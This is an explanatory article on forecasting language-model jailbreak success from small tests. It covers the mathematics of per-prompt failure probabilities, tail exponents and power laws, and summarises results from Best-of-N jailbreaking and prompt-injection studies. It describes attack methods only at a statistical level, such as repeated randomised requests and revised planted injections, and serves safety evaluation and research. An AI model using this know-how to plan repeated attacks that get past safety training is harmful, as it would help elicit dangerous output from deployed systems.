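# How the lower tail of per-prompt failure probabilities governs safety extrapolation

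## Failure probabilities that differ from prompt to prompt

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give harmful answers that their developers trained them to withhold. Developers and outside researchers test for these failures by running a set of prompts, often harmful requests, through a model and counting how many produce a harmful answer. In most tests, they try each prompt once, or perhaps a few dozen times, but a determined attacker can repeat a request thousands of times. Safety extrapolation means forecasting the result of those thousands of attempts from the testers' few attempts.

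Differences in failure probability between prompts complicate the forecast. A model may fail on one prompt half the time and on another once in ten thousand attempts. Prompts that rarely cause failures form the lower tail of the distribution of failure probabilities, the part close to zero. The number of prompts that still have no failure after a very long run of attempts depends largely on this tail, which a small test measures less accurately than the rest of the distribution.

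### Why a prompt has a failure probability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Two runs of the same prompt can differ at a single token and end in quite different answers.

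On ordinary servers, a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. In an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the open model Qwen3-235B answered a harmless request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

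Safety behaviour varies in the same way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each (a seed fixes the sequence of random draws). Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs, and 5–12% did so at temperature 0 alone. Stability varied widely with the type of request. Among requests for copyrighted text, 89% fell below Larsen's threshold for a stable prompt, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

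The failure probability, p, is the chance that one attempt on a given prompt yields the misbehaviour, with the model, the settings and the method of judging held fixed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the same quantity the elicitation probability of a query, and found many queries for which it was below 0.01 but above zero. The settings must be fixed because changing them can change p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their models solved the most programming problems at temperature 0.2 when it had one try at each, but at temperature 0.8 when it had 100. Larsen's 20 runs mix four temperatures, so they show that answers vary but do not estimate a single p for each prompt.

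### Attempts, judges and budgets

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide an attempt into three steps. An attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, the model responds, and a judge scores the response 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each step can involve chance, and every new attempt repeats all three. Defined this way, the failure probability p describes the attacker, model and judge together.

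The judge is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Large studies mostly use another language model as the judge, and the choice of judge affects the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, Larsen found that labels changed on 32% of the prompts with one judge and on 27.3% with another. Small errors matter most when p is near zero. A judge that wrongly marks one safe response in a thousand as a failure will make a prompt with p = 0 look like one with p = 0.001.

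The budget, N, is the number of attempts made on each prompt in the situation being forecast, and n is the smaller number made in testing. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of prompts that fail at least once in N attempts. In capability research the same quantity is called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. There, p is the chance of solving a problem, and an answer key or automatic checks on a program replace the judge. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formulas to mathematics problems and to jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety training).

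These formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p stays the same across attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* and exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts. That rules out attacks like those in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests AI agents against prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in the material that an agent reads. It allows up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, with revisions along the way. The original injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of the tasks, depending on the agent, and the revised ones on 30.66–95.41%. Each revision changes the prompt and therefore p, so these figures are not values of ASR@64 as defined above.

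### From one prompt to a set of prompts

Take a single prompt with failure probability p. One attempt goes by without a failure with probability 1 − p. Because the attempts are independent, the chance that all N go by without a failure is the product of N such factors, (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.001 this comes to 0.1% at one attempt, 9.5% at 100, 63% at 1,000 and more than 99.99% at 10,000.

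For a set of prompts, the average of (1 − p)^N over the set gives the surviving share, S(N), which is the expected share of prompts with no failure in N attempts. ASR@N equals 1 − S(N). If f(p) is the density of failure probabilities among the prompts, the average becomes an integral:

S(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1.

Averaging the failure probabilities before putting them into the formula for one prompt gives the wrong result. For example, in a set of two prompts, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.001, the average is 0.2505.

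| Attempts (N) | Chance of a failure, p = 0.5 | Chance of a failure, p = 0.001 | ASR@N | Shortcut with p = 0.2505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 50% | 94% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 55% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The prompt with p = 0.5 fails almost at once, so later growth in ASR@N comes from the prompt with p = 0.001, which contributes very little to the average p. For any N above 1, (1 − p)^N is convex in p, so its average over unequal prompts is larger than its value at the average p (Jensen's inequality). Using the average p for every prompt therefore always understates the share of prompts that have not yet failed and overstates ASR@N.

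The shortcut of giving every problem the average probability also fails on real data. Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. If every problem had had a 28.8% chance, ten attempts would have solved about 97% of them and 100 attempts practically all, but Codex solved only 70.2% with 100 attempts. Three of the problems had single-attempt probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At 0.005, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only 39%.

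The success rate at one attempt (ASR@1) also doesn't determine which of two attacks is more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the method with the lower ASR@1 had overtaken the other by N = 15 attempts.

### Mixture models and the Beta distribution

A test set of a few hundred prompts has a few hundred unknown failure probabilities. A mixture model treats each prompt's probability p as a draw from one shared distribution, and each attempt on that prompt fails with probability p. Two or three parameters can describe the distribution, and testers can estimate them from the failure counts.

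The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has the density

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β).

The denominator B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. The parameter α controls the density near p = 0. As p approaches 0, the density grows without bound if α is below 1, so the set contains many prompts on which the model almost never fails, and falls to zero if α is above 1. The parameter β controls the density near p = 1 in the same way. The distribution is flat when both parameters equal 1. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) gives the mean as α/(α + β), with the probabilities clustering more tightly around it as α + β increases.

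The Beta distribution is appealing partly because it is easy to update. Feng and colleagues note that if a prompt's p comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution and the prompt fails k times in n attempts, the updated distribution for p is also a Beta, with parameters α + k and β + n − k.

Two Beta distributions with the same mean can give very different forecasts. The mean failure probability is 0.1 both for α = 1, β = 9 and for α = 0.1, β = 0.9, so the expected attack success rate with one attempt per prompt is 10% in either case. After 100 attempts per prompt, the expected share of prompts with no successful attack is 8% for α = 1 and 59% for α = 0.1. After 1,000 attempts, the shares are 0.9% and 47%.

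The difference arises when p is close to zero, where the factor (1 − p)^(β−1) is nearly 1 and the density is roughly proportional to p^(α−1). The share of prompts with a failure probability below p therefore shrinks like p^α, which is why α is called the tail exponent. When the budget N is large, the surviving share falls like N^(−α).

### The unbiased estimate and where it stops

Testers never see p itself. For each prompt they see c failures (or, in capability tests, c successes) in n attempts. The obvious estimate puts the observed rate into the formula and gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is too low on average, and replaced it. They took the pass@k measure itself from work of 2019 by Kulal and colleagues, who generated exactly k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them worked. Results obtained that way can vary a good deal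 from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate n programs, with n at least as large as k, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n without putting any back, contain no success. Suppose that one attempt in 200 succeeded and k is 100. A random half of the attempts misses the single success half the time, so the estimate of pass@100 for this problem is 50%.

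The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated tests. Any k attempts chosen without regard to their results are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction averages over every possible choice of k attempts, which leaves the expected value unchanged. For a problem with p = 0.005, the true pass@100 is 39%. Over many tests of 200 attempts, the estimate of Chen and colleagues averages 39% and the obvious estimate about 33%. The obvious estimate is too low because Jensen's inequality also applies to the noise in a single prompt's observed rate, whereas pooling unequal prompts makes the estimate too high.

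At k = n, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. For k above n it is undefined, because 300 attempts cannot be chosen from 200. No estimate of (1 − p)^N computed from c successes in n attempts is unbiased when N is larger than n. The expected value of any such estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while (1 − p)^N has degree N, so the two cannot agree at every p. Any figure for a budget larger than the tested one is an extrapolation and needs some assumption about how p varies among prompts.

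### The distance between tests and use

Chen and colleagues did not need to extrapolate because they made 200 attempts per problem and reported pass@k only up to k = 100. Safety forecasts extend beyond the number of attempts sampled. Feng and colleagues forecast ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per prompt, and Kazdan and colleagues forecast results for budgets of up to 1,000 attempts from an average of 1 to 100 per prompt. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* went to 10,000 attempts per prompt and reached attack success rates of 89% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a set of 159 prompts, that budget requires generating and judging 1.59 million responses.

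Large user bases widen the gap. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. But most of those queries are different from one another, and only repeated attempts on the same prompt add to N.

A test of 100 attempts usually can't distinguish prompts that have very different chances of failing over 10,000 attempts. A prompt with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of no failures in 100 attempts, and a prompt with p = 0.00001 has a 99.9% chance. Over 10,000 attempts, the first will almost certainly fail at least once, while the second has a 9.5% chance of doing so.

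### Notation in the literature

Papers on this subject use conflicting symbols, and some of the conflicts reverse the meaning of a result. Levi uses p for the chance of failing to solve a problem, so hard problems are near p = 1 and Levi's β corresponds to α. Levi's reported β of about 0.35 on mathematics and coding tasks is therefore a tail exponent of α ≈ 0.35. Schaeffer and colleagues write the exponent as b, with a density proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, start from the probability of a safe answer and write the exponent as ν̂. They add a second parameter, μ̂, for cases in which even the safest prompts have some minimum chance of failing. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses an exponent ν_eff(N), the slope measured at a budget of N, which changes as N grows.

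| Source | Chance on one attempt (p) | Attempts in testing (n) | Budget forecast (N) | ASR@N or pass@k | Tail exponent (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | p, or pass@1 | n | k | pass@k | none |
| Levi | 1 − p_i | none (n counts problems) | k | pass@k | β |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | pass_i@1, ASR_i@1 | none | k | pass_D@k, ASR_D@k | b |
| Kazdan and colleagues | pass_i@1 | b_i | k | pass_D@k | α |
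| Feng and colleagues | θ_i | n | N | ASR@N | α |
| Halder and colleagues | 1 − p(z) | none | k | Π_k | ν̂ (when μ̂ = 0) |
| Jones and colleagues | p_ELICIT | none (m counts test queries) | none (n counts queries in deployment) | none | none |

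## How prompts near zero set the large-budget curve

After testers make N attempts on every prompt, nearly all the prompts with no failures have a failure probability of about 1/N or less. The tail exponent α, which describes how many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero, therefore determines how fast the surviving share S(N) falls at large budgets.

### Which prompts survive N attempts

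When p is small, a prompt's chance of producing no failures in N attempts, (1 − p)^N, is very close to e^(−pN), which depends only on pN, the expected number of failures. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.7% when pN is 5, 37% when it is 1, and 90% when it is 0.1.

| Failure probability (p) | No failure in 100 attempts | No failure in 1,000 | No failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
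| 0.001 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Each tenfold increase in the budget lowers the boundary between failed and surviving prompts by a factor of ten. At N = 1,000, prompts with p = 0.05 and p = 0.5 will both almost certainly have failed, but a prompt with p = 0.005 is much more likely to have failed than one with p = 0.0001.

### From the density near zero to a power law

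Suppose that for all p below some small value δ, the density of failure probabilities is close to

f(p) = C·p^(α−1),

where C and α are positive constants. The Beta distribution has this form near zero, but the argument does not need a Beta distribution and assumes nothing about the density above δ.

Prompts with failure probabilities above δ are the first to become negligible in S(N) as N grows. Each survives with probability at most (1 − δ)^N, so together they add at most that amount to S(N). For δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000, this is less than 10^(−22).

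For the prompts below δ, e^(−pN) can replace (1 − p)^N. The logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − …, so the replacement changes the exponent by about Np²/2. For a prompt with p = 1/N, that is only 1/(2N). This leaves

S(N) ≈ C ∫ p^(α−1) e^(−pN) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = δ.

Now substitute z = pN, the expected number of failures. Then p = z/N and dp = dz/N, so p^(α−1) dp becomes N^(−α) z^(α−1) dz. The upper limit becomes δN, which grows without bound as N increases. The factor e^(−z) makes the part of the integral at large z negligible, so the limit can go to infinity:

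S(N) ≈ C·N^(−α) ∫ z^(α−1) e^(−z) dz = C·Γ(α)·N^(−α), with the integral taken from 0 to infinity.

The integral is the gamma function Γ(α), which extends the factorial to non-integers. It does not contain N, so only the factor N^(−α) depends on the budget. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) derive the same result with this substitution in *More Bang for the Buck*.

The integrand also gives the distribution of p among prompts that survive N attempts. With α = 0.35, about 90% of these prompts have p below 1/N, and more than 99% have p below 3/N. These proportions are the same at every large budget.

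As a rule of thumb, when α is between 0 and 1, the share of prompts that survive N attempts is nearly the same as the share with a failure probability below 1/N. Integrating the density shows that the share with a failure probability below p is (C/α)·p^α, which equals (C/α)·N^(−α) at p = 1/N. The surviving share is Γ(α + 1) times this, because α·Γ(α) = Γ(α + 1), and Γ(α + 1) lies between 0.88 and 1 for these values of α.

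A smaller α means that more prompts have failure probabilities very close to zero. More prompts therefore remain unbroken as the budget grows, so S(N) falls more slowly and ASR@N rises more slowly. To halve S(N), testers need about 7.2 times as many attempts when α is 0.35, but only about 2.7 times as many when α is 0.7. A forecaster who underestimates the number of prompts near zero will predict too high an ASR@N at large budgets.

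### An exponential for each prompt and a power law for the average

Schaeffer and colleagues came to this result through a puzzling pattern in earlier work. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of pass@k on mathematics and coding problems falls as a power of the number of attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported the same pattern for attack success rates. Once most prompts have failed, the negative logarithm is close to the surviving share, S(N). For example, when S(N) is 10%, −log(ASR@N) is 0.105.

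On a single prompt, however, the chance of no failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of no failure drops from 36.6% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000, a factor of about 8,500. A power law with exponent 0.35 falls only by a factor of 2.2 over the same range. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreak prompts and found that every curve fell exponentially. This was true even for Llama 3 8B, whose average over the prompts does not follow a power law.

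The average falls more slowly because prompts with large p fail early, leaving prompts with ever smaller failure probabilities. At N = 100, the fall in S(N) comes mostly from prompts with p around 0.01, and at N = 10,000 from prompts with p around 0.0001. Each group disappears exponentially, but prompts with p ten or a hundred times smaller always remain. When the density of p has the form C·p^(α−1), these groups occur in the proportions that make S(N) follow a power law.

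Psychologists found the same effect in human memory and learning. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes a reanalysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 24 skill-learning experiments with 475 people. An exponential curve fitted more than 80% of the individual cases better than a power function did, but the power function fitted the averaged data better. The paper's own experiment, which used the sense of balance, gave a similar result. For individual participants, the power function's error was on average 31% greater than the exponential's, but the errors were almost equal when the researchers fitted one curve to all 921 data points.

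Levi built on Hutter's 2021 model of learning curves, in which a learner makes an error on any feature that has not yet appeared in its training data. A feature with frequency θ is still missing after n training examples with probability (1 − θ)^n, and averaging this probability over many features of unequal frequency again gives a power law. Rare features in this model correspond to prompts with small p.

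### The two theorems and the conditions they need

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the result in both directions. Their sufficiency theorem assumes that the density near zero equals C·p^(α−1) plus a remainder no larger than a multiple of p^(α−1+θ), for some θ > 0. Under this assumption, the ratio of −log(ASR@N) to C·Γ(α)·N^(−α) tends to 1 as N grows. The same formula approximates S(N) with a relative error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/N when θ ≥ 1, and at least as fast as N^(−θ) when θ is smaller.

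By the necessity theorem, if −log(ASR@N) approaches A·N^(−α) for some constant A, then the density near zero must behave like (A/Γ(α))·p^(α−1). No other shape near zero can produce a power law that continues indefinitely.

This converse needs a regularity condition, and Schaeffer and colleagues give theirs rather loosely. They assume that no prompts sit at exactly p = 0, and that the density is continuous near zero and free of "pathological oscillations". Taken literally, continuity at zero would exclude every α below 1, because the density then grows without bound. Nor is continuity enough when α is above 1. Consider a density proportional to

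p^(α−1)·(1 + ½ sin(1/p)).

As p approaches zero, the sine term oscillates so rapidly that its positive and negative parts cancel in the average. S(N) therefore follows an exact power law at large N, even though the density keeps oscillating between 0.5 and 1.5 times a pure power of p.

The usual remedy is to require a monotone density near zero, meaning one that only rises or only falls when p is small enough. *Bivariate Bernstein-gamma functions, potential measures, and asymptotics of exponential functionals* (2023) lists the relevant result, the monotone density theorem, among the field's standard facts. A Beta distribution satisfies the condition.

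A forecaster can avoid the condition by using the share of prompts with failure probability below p instead of the density at p. Levi notes that the average over prompts is a Laplace transform, an integral of a distribution against a decaying exponential. Setting σ = −log(1 − p) turns (1 − p)^N into e^(−σN) exactly, and σ is nearly equal to p when p is small. Karamata's Tauberian theorem, a classical result about Laplace transforms, therefore applies. *A continuity theorem for generalised signed measures* (2022) gives the theorem for any positive measure, with the constant Γ(ρ + 1), where ρ is the exponent. That version links large values of the variable to small values of the transform's argument, but the theorem also holds with zero and infinity exchanged. So S(N) approaches A·N^(−α) as N grows if and only if the share of prompts with failure probability below p approaches A·p^α/Γ(α + 1)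 as p goes to zero. The rule of thumb about 1/N is this statement evaluated at p = 1/N.

Both directions concern the limit of very large N. Testers observe a curve over a limited range of budgets, so they learn mainly about the corresponding range of p. A power law seen between 100 and 10,000 attempts constrains the distribution roughly between p = 0.01 and p = 0.0001. Below p = 0.0001, the distribution could have almost any shape.

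### The Beta distribution worked through

For a Beta distribution the surviving share has an exact formula:

S(N) = Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + N)].

For whole numbers N, this equals a product of N fractions,

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

Each fraction is the chance that a prompt with no failures so far will not fail on the next attempt. The fractions approach 1 as the number of attempts grows, because the prompts that have not yet failed are increasingly those with tiny failure probabilities. At large N the formula approaches Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)·N^(−α).

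With α = 0.35, the value Levi reported for mathematics and coding tasks, and β = 3.15, the mean failure probability is 0.35/3.5 = 0.1. The first fraction gives S(1) = 90%, and the product gives 59% after 10 attempts, 28.5% after 100 and 12.8% after 1,000. The large-N formula, 1.44·N^(−0.35), is too high at small budgets (64% at N = 10), but it is within about 1% of the exact value at N = 100 and matches the exact percentage to one decimal place at N = 1,000.

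In this distribution, 14.4% of the prompts have p below 0.001, slightly more than the 12.8% that produce no failure in N = 1,000 attempts. The average failure probability among that 12.8% is α/(α + β + N), or about 0.00035. The average over the whole set is nearly 300 times higher.

Changing β while keeping α fixed mainly redistributes the prompts with larger failure probabilities. The table compares the example with a distribution that has the same α but a mean of 0.5, and with one that has the example's mean but twice its α.

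| Attempts (N) | S(N), α = 0.35, β = 3.15, mean 0.1 | S(N), α = 0.35, β = 0.35, mean 0.5 | S(N), α = 0.7, β = 6.3, mean 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 59.0% | 22.7% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 28.5% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.8% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

With α = 0.35, the surviving share eventually falls by 55% for every tenfold increase in attempts, whether the mean failure probability is 0.1 or 0.5. Raising the mean from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the constant in front of N^(−0.35) from 1.44 to 0.51 but does not change the exponent. With α = 0.7, the surviving share eventually falls by 80% per tenfold increase. As a result, beyond about 250 attempts, more prompts survive in the α = 0.35 set with a mean of 0.5 than in the α = 0.7 set with a mean of 0.1.

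The constant changes because a different β also changes C, the amount of weight near zero. If a developer's fix or a new attack moved prompts from p = 0.3 to p = 0.6 and left the others as they were, the constant and the large-budget curve would stay the same. Adding easy prompts to a test set changes the constant but not the exponent. If testers double the set by adding prompts that always fail, C halves, and so does S(N) at every budget of one or more attempts.

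Distributions outside the Beta family follow the same rule. Schaeffer and colleagues worked out several of them:

| Distribution of p | S(N) at large N |
|---|---|
| The same p for every prompt | (1 − p)^N |
| Uniform from 0 to b | 1/(bN) |
| Any continuous density with value c > 0 at p = 0 | c/N |
| Kumaraswamy, density αβ·p^(α−1)·(1 − p^α)^(β−1) | αβ·Γ(α)·N^(−α) |
| Uniform from a to b, with a above 0 | (1 − a)^(N+1)/((b − a)·N) |
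| Density proportional to 1/p, from a to b, with a above 0 | proportional to (1 − a)^N/N |

A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 and one from 0 to 0.1 have very different means, but S(N) falls as 1/N for both. After 1,000 attempts, about 0.1% of the prompts survive in the first case and 1% in the second. The table omits the log-normal distribution because its lower tail shrinks faster than any power of p. As a result, the exponent measured at N rises slowly with N, as *Escaping Alignment* derives.

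The tail exponent α also determines how many attempts testers need in total. A prompt with failure probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to produce its first failure. If α is 1 or less, so many prompts have p near zero that the average of 1/p over all prompts is infinite. Meir and colleagues call α below 1 the more common case for language models. They study a tester who stays with each problem until the model solves it, and find that the expected number of different problems solved grows as the total number of attempts to the power α. With α = 0.35, ten times as many attempts solve only 2.2 times as many problems, because most attempts go to a few very hard ones. Moving on after every attempt and dropping solved problems avoids this. Meir and colleagues prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts does better when the tester doesn't know the difficulties in advance.

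### Prompts that never fail

The power law assumes that failure probabilities come arbitrarily close to zero but that no prompts have p exactly equal to zero. If a share w of the prompts can never fail, the distribution has a point mass at zero and

S(N) = w + (1 − w)·S₁(N),

where S₁(N) is the surviving share among the other prompts. As N grows, S₁(N) goes to zero and S(N) levels off at w. ASR@N never rises above 1 − w, however many attempts an attacker makes. Levi includes such a ceiling in the formula for pass@k, as a factor that multiplies the whole curve, on the grounds that real models may never solve some problems.

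### A smallest failure probability above zero

The curve changes in the opposite direction if every prompt has at least some minimum chance of failing. Halder and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this case, writing e^(−μ) for the largest probability of a safe answer, 1 − p, among the prompts. The smallest failure probability is then 1 − e^(−μ), which is close to μ when μ is small. They assume that the share of prompts whose safe probability lies within a fraction ε of that largest value behaves like c·ε^ν as ε goes to zero. Under this assumption, at large N,

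S(N) ≈ c·Γ(ν + 1)·e^(−μN)·N^(−ν).

The proof idea is to divide every prompt's safe probability by the largest one, which takes a common factor of e^(−μN) out of the average. The rescaled failure probabilities ε reach down to zero, so the earlier derivation applies with ε in place of p and gives the factor N^(−ν). When μ = 0, the exponential factor equals 1, ν equals the tail exponent α, and c equals C/α, so the formula matches the earlier result.

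On a log-log plot, the power law is a straight line with slope −ν. The exponential factor changes the slope to −(ν + μN), so the curve steepens as the budget grows. With ν = 0.35 and μ = 0.001, ν and μN are equal at 350 attempts. At 10 attempts, the exponential factor lowers S(N) by only 1%, which could easily go unnoticed in a small test.

The next table shows both modifications of the Beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 3.15. In one column, 5% of the prompts never fail and the rest follow the original distribution. In the other, the failure probabilities are rescaled so that the smallest is 0.001.

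| Attempts (N) | Original S(N) | S(N) with 5% of prompts at p = 0 | S(N) with a minimum p of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.0% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| 100 | 28.5% | 32.0% | 25.8% |
| 1,000 | 12.8% | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 10.4% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 6.1% | practically 0% |

The three curves differ by less than three percentage points at 10 attempts, but at 10,000 the surviving share ranges from about one prompt in ten to three in a million. Exponential curves can also arise without a common minimum, because in any finite set where every p is above zero, the prompt with the smallest p eventually dominates the average. *Escaping Alignment* explains the exponential endings reported in jailbreak data this way.

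## Measured distributions in mathematics, code and jailbreak tests

The two 2024 studies that first reported the power law also supplied the data from which later researchers estimated how p varies among prompts.

### Mathematics and programming problems

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama 3 chat models 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 school-level word problems (GSM8K), 128 harder math problems (MATH), 130 theorems to prove in the computer-checked language Lean, and 140 programming-contest problems (CodeContests). They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each of 300 real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250.

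Weak models gained the most from repeated attempts. Pythia 160M, a very small open model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Gemma 2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. For each model, that result implies with 95% confidence that the average p across the problems is less than about two in a million, but it can't show whether p is exactly zero.

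The results for individual problems show directly how p varies. Of the 128 GSM8K problems, Llama 3 8B solved 84 in more than 75% of its attempts, 29 in 25–75%, 10 in 10–25%, and 5 in 10% or less.

The power law fitted most of these curves, but not the one for Llama 3 8B on the Lean theorems. Brown and colleagues also noticed that when the number of attempts is on a logarithmic axis, models from one family have nearly the same curve, shifted left or right. For small p, such a shift means that p is higher for a better model by roughly the same factor on every problem, which leaves the tail exponent α unchanged.

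### Jailbreak attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* used 159 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection, with up to 10,000 text attempts per request and up to 7,200 image or audio attempts. Each attempt used a new random variation of the request, so a request's p is an average over its variations.

One attempt with the unaltered request succeeded on none of the requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro and on 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After 10,000 text attempts, the attack success rate was 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 94% for Llama 3 8B. Rates ranged from 25% to 88% with images and from 59% to 87% with audio.

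On the Claude and GPT models, 53–71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22–30% on the Gemini models. This suggests that more of the Gemini models' failure probabilities lie below 0.01.

Mostly the same requests were hard for every model. The rank correlation between two models in the number of attempts each request needed was typically 0.6–0.8. A test set's lower tail therefore depends partly on which requests its designers chose.

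The value of p can also differ greatly depending on whether "prompt" means a fixed text or a request with random variations. When the testers resubmitted the exact text that had once produced a harmful answer, it produced another 15–46% of the time, depending on the model. Many of the same requests had needed hundreds or thousands of random variations to produce the first harmful answer. A forecast therefore has to use the same definition of a prompt as the test it is based on.

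### Fitted exponents

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve −log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b) to the jailbreak data, and the same curve with pass@N in place of ASR@N to the Pythia results on MATH. The last two columns below follow from their values of a and b. The final column gives the exponent at which the surviving share S(N) is falling when N = 10,000.

| Model | Test | Fitted b | Success at N = 10,000 on the fitted curve | Exponent of S(N) at N = 10,000 |
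|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | MATH | 0.194 | 26% | 0.09 |
| Pythia 160M | MATH | 0.280 | 39% unsolved, 61% solved | 0.22 |
| Pythia 410M | MATH | 0.286 | 67% | 0.23 |
| Pythia 1B | MATH | 0.315 | 74% | 0.27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | MATH | 0.336 | 83% | 0.31 |
| Pythia 6.9B | MATH | 0.348 | 84% | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | MATH | 0.370 | 87% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | HarmBench | 0.256 | 55% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | HarmBench | 0.303 | 69% | 0.25 |
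| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HarmBench | 0.312 | 82% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 0.395 | 91% | 0.38 |
| Claude 3 Opus | HarmBench | 0.448 | 96% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | HarmBench | 0.492 | 96% | 0.48 |

Schaeffer and colleagues list Claude 3 Opus as "Claude 3.5 Opus".

The last column is lower than b because −log(ASR@N) is close to the surviving share, S(N), only once most prompts have failed. If y is −log(ASR@N), S(N) falls with exponent b·y/(e^y − 1), which approaches b as y goes to zero. The two exponents nearly agree for Pythia 12B. Pythia 70M still has about three quarters of its problems unsolved at 10,000 attempts, so its exponent of 0.194 is weak evidence of how many problems have a success probability close to zero.

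The fits also disagree somewhat with the shifted curves that Brown and colleagues described. If the curves were only shifted, two Pythia models' curves would be equally steep where the models solve the same share of problems. In the fits, the ratio of the slopes there equals the ratio of the models' exponents, so the 12B model's curve is almost twice as steep as the 70M model's.

Jailbreak data also do not follow a power law exactly. The GPT-4o data in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* bend slightly below the fitted line, and *Escaping Alignment* later found no clean power law in attack success rates.

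Schaeffer and colleagues modeled the spread of p with a Kumaraswamy distribution, which resembles the Beta, and added a third parameter, c, for the largest possible p. The usual two-parameter version covers 0 to 1, but in most of these data sets the largest p was nearer 0.01 or 0.1. Scaling by c doesn't change the tail exponent, but it increases the number of attempts needed to reach the same point on the curve. With c = 0.01, it takes 10,000 attempts to reach the point that about 100 would reach without the scaling.

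For the Pythia models, the exponents from these distributions agreed closely with those from the curves. They agreed less well for the jailbreak data, probably because of how the testers collected them. Brown and colleagues made all 10,000 attempts on every problem, but the jailbreak testers worked in batches of 60 and stopped after the first batch that contained a success. This inflates the observed success rate. For a prompt with p = 0.001, the observed rate averages about 0.003. The inflation is smaller for larger p (about 1.4 times at p = 0.01), so the measured probabilities are less spread out than the true ones.

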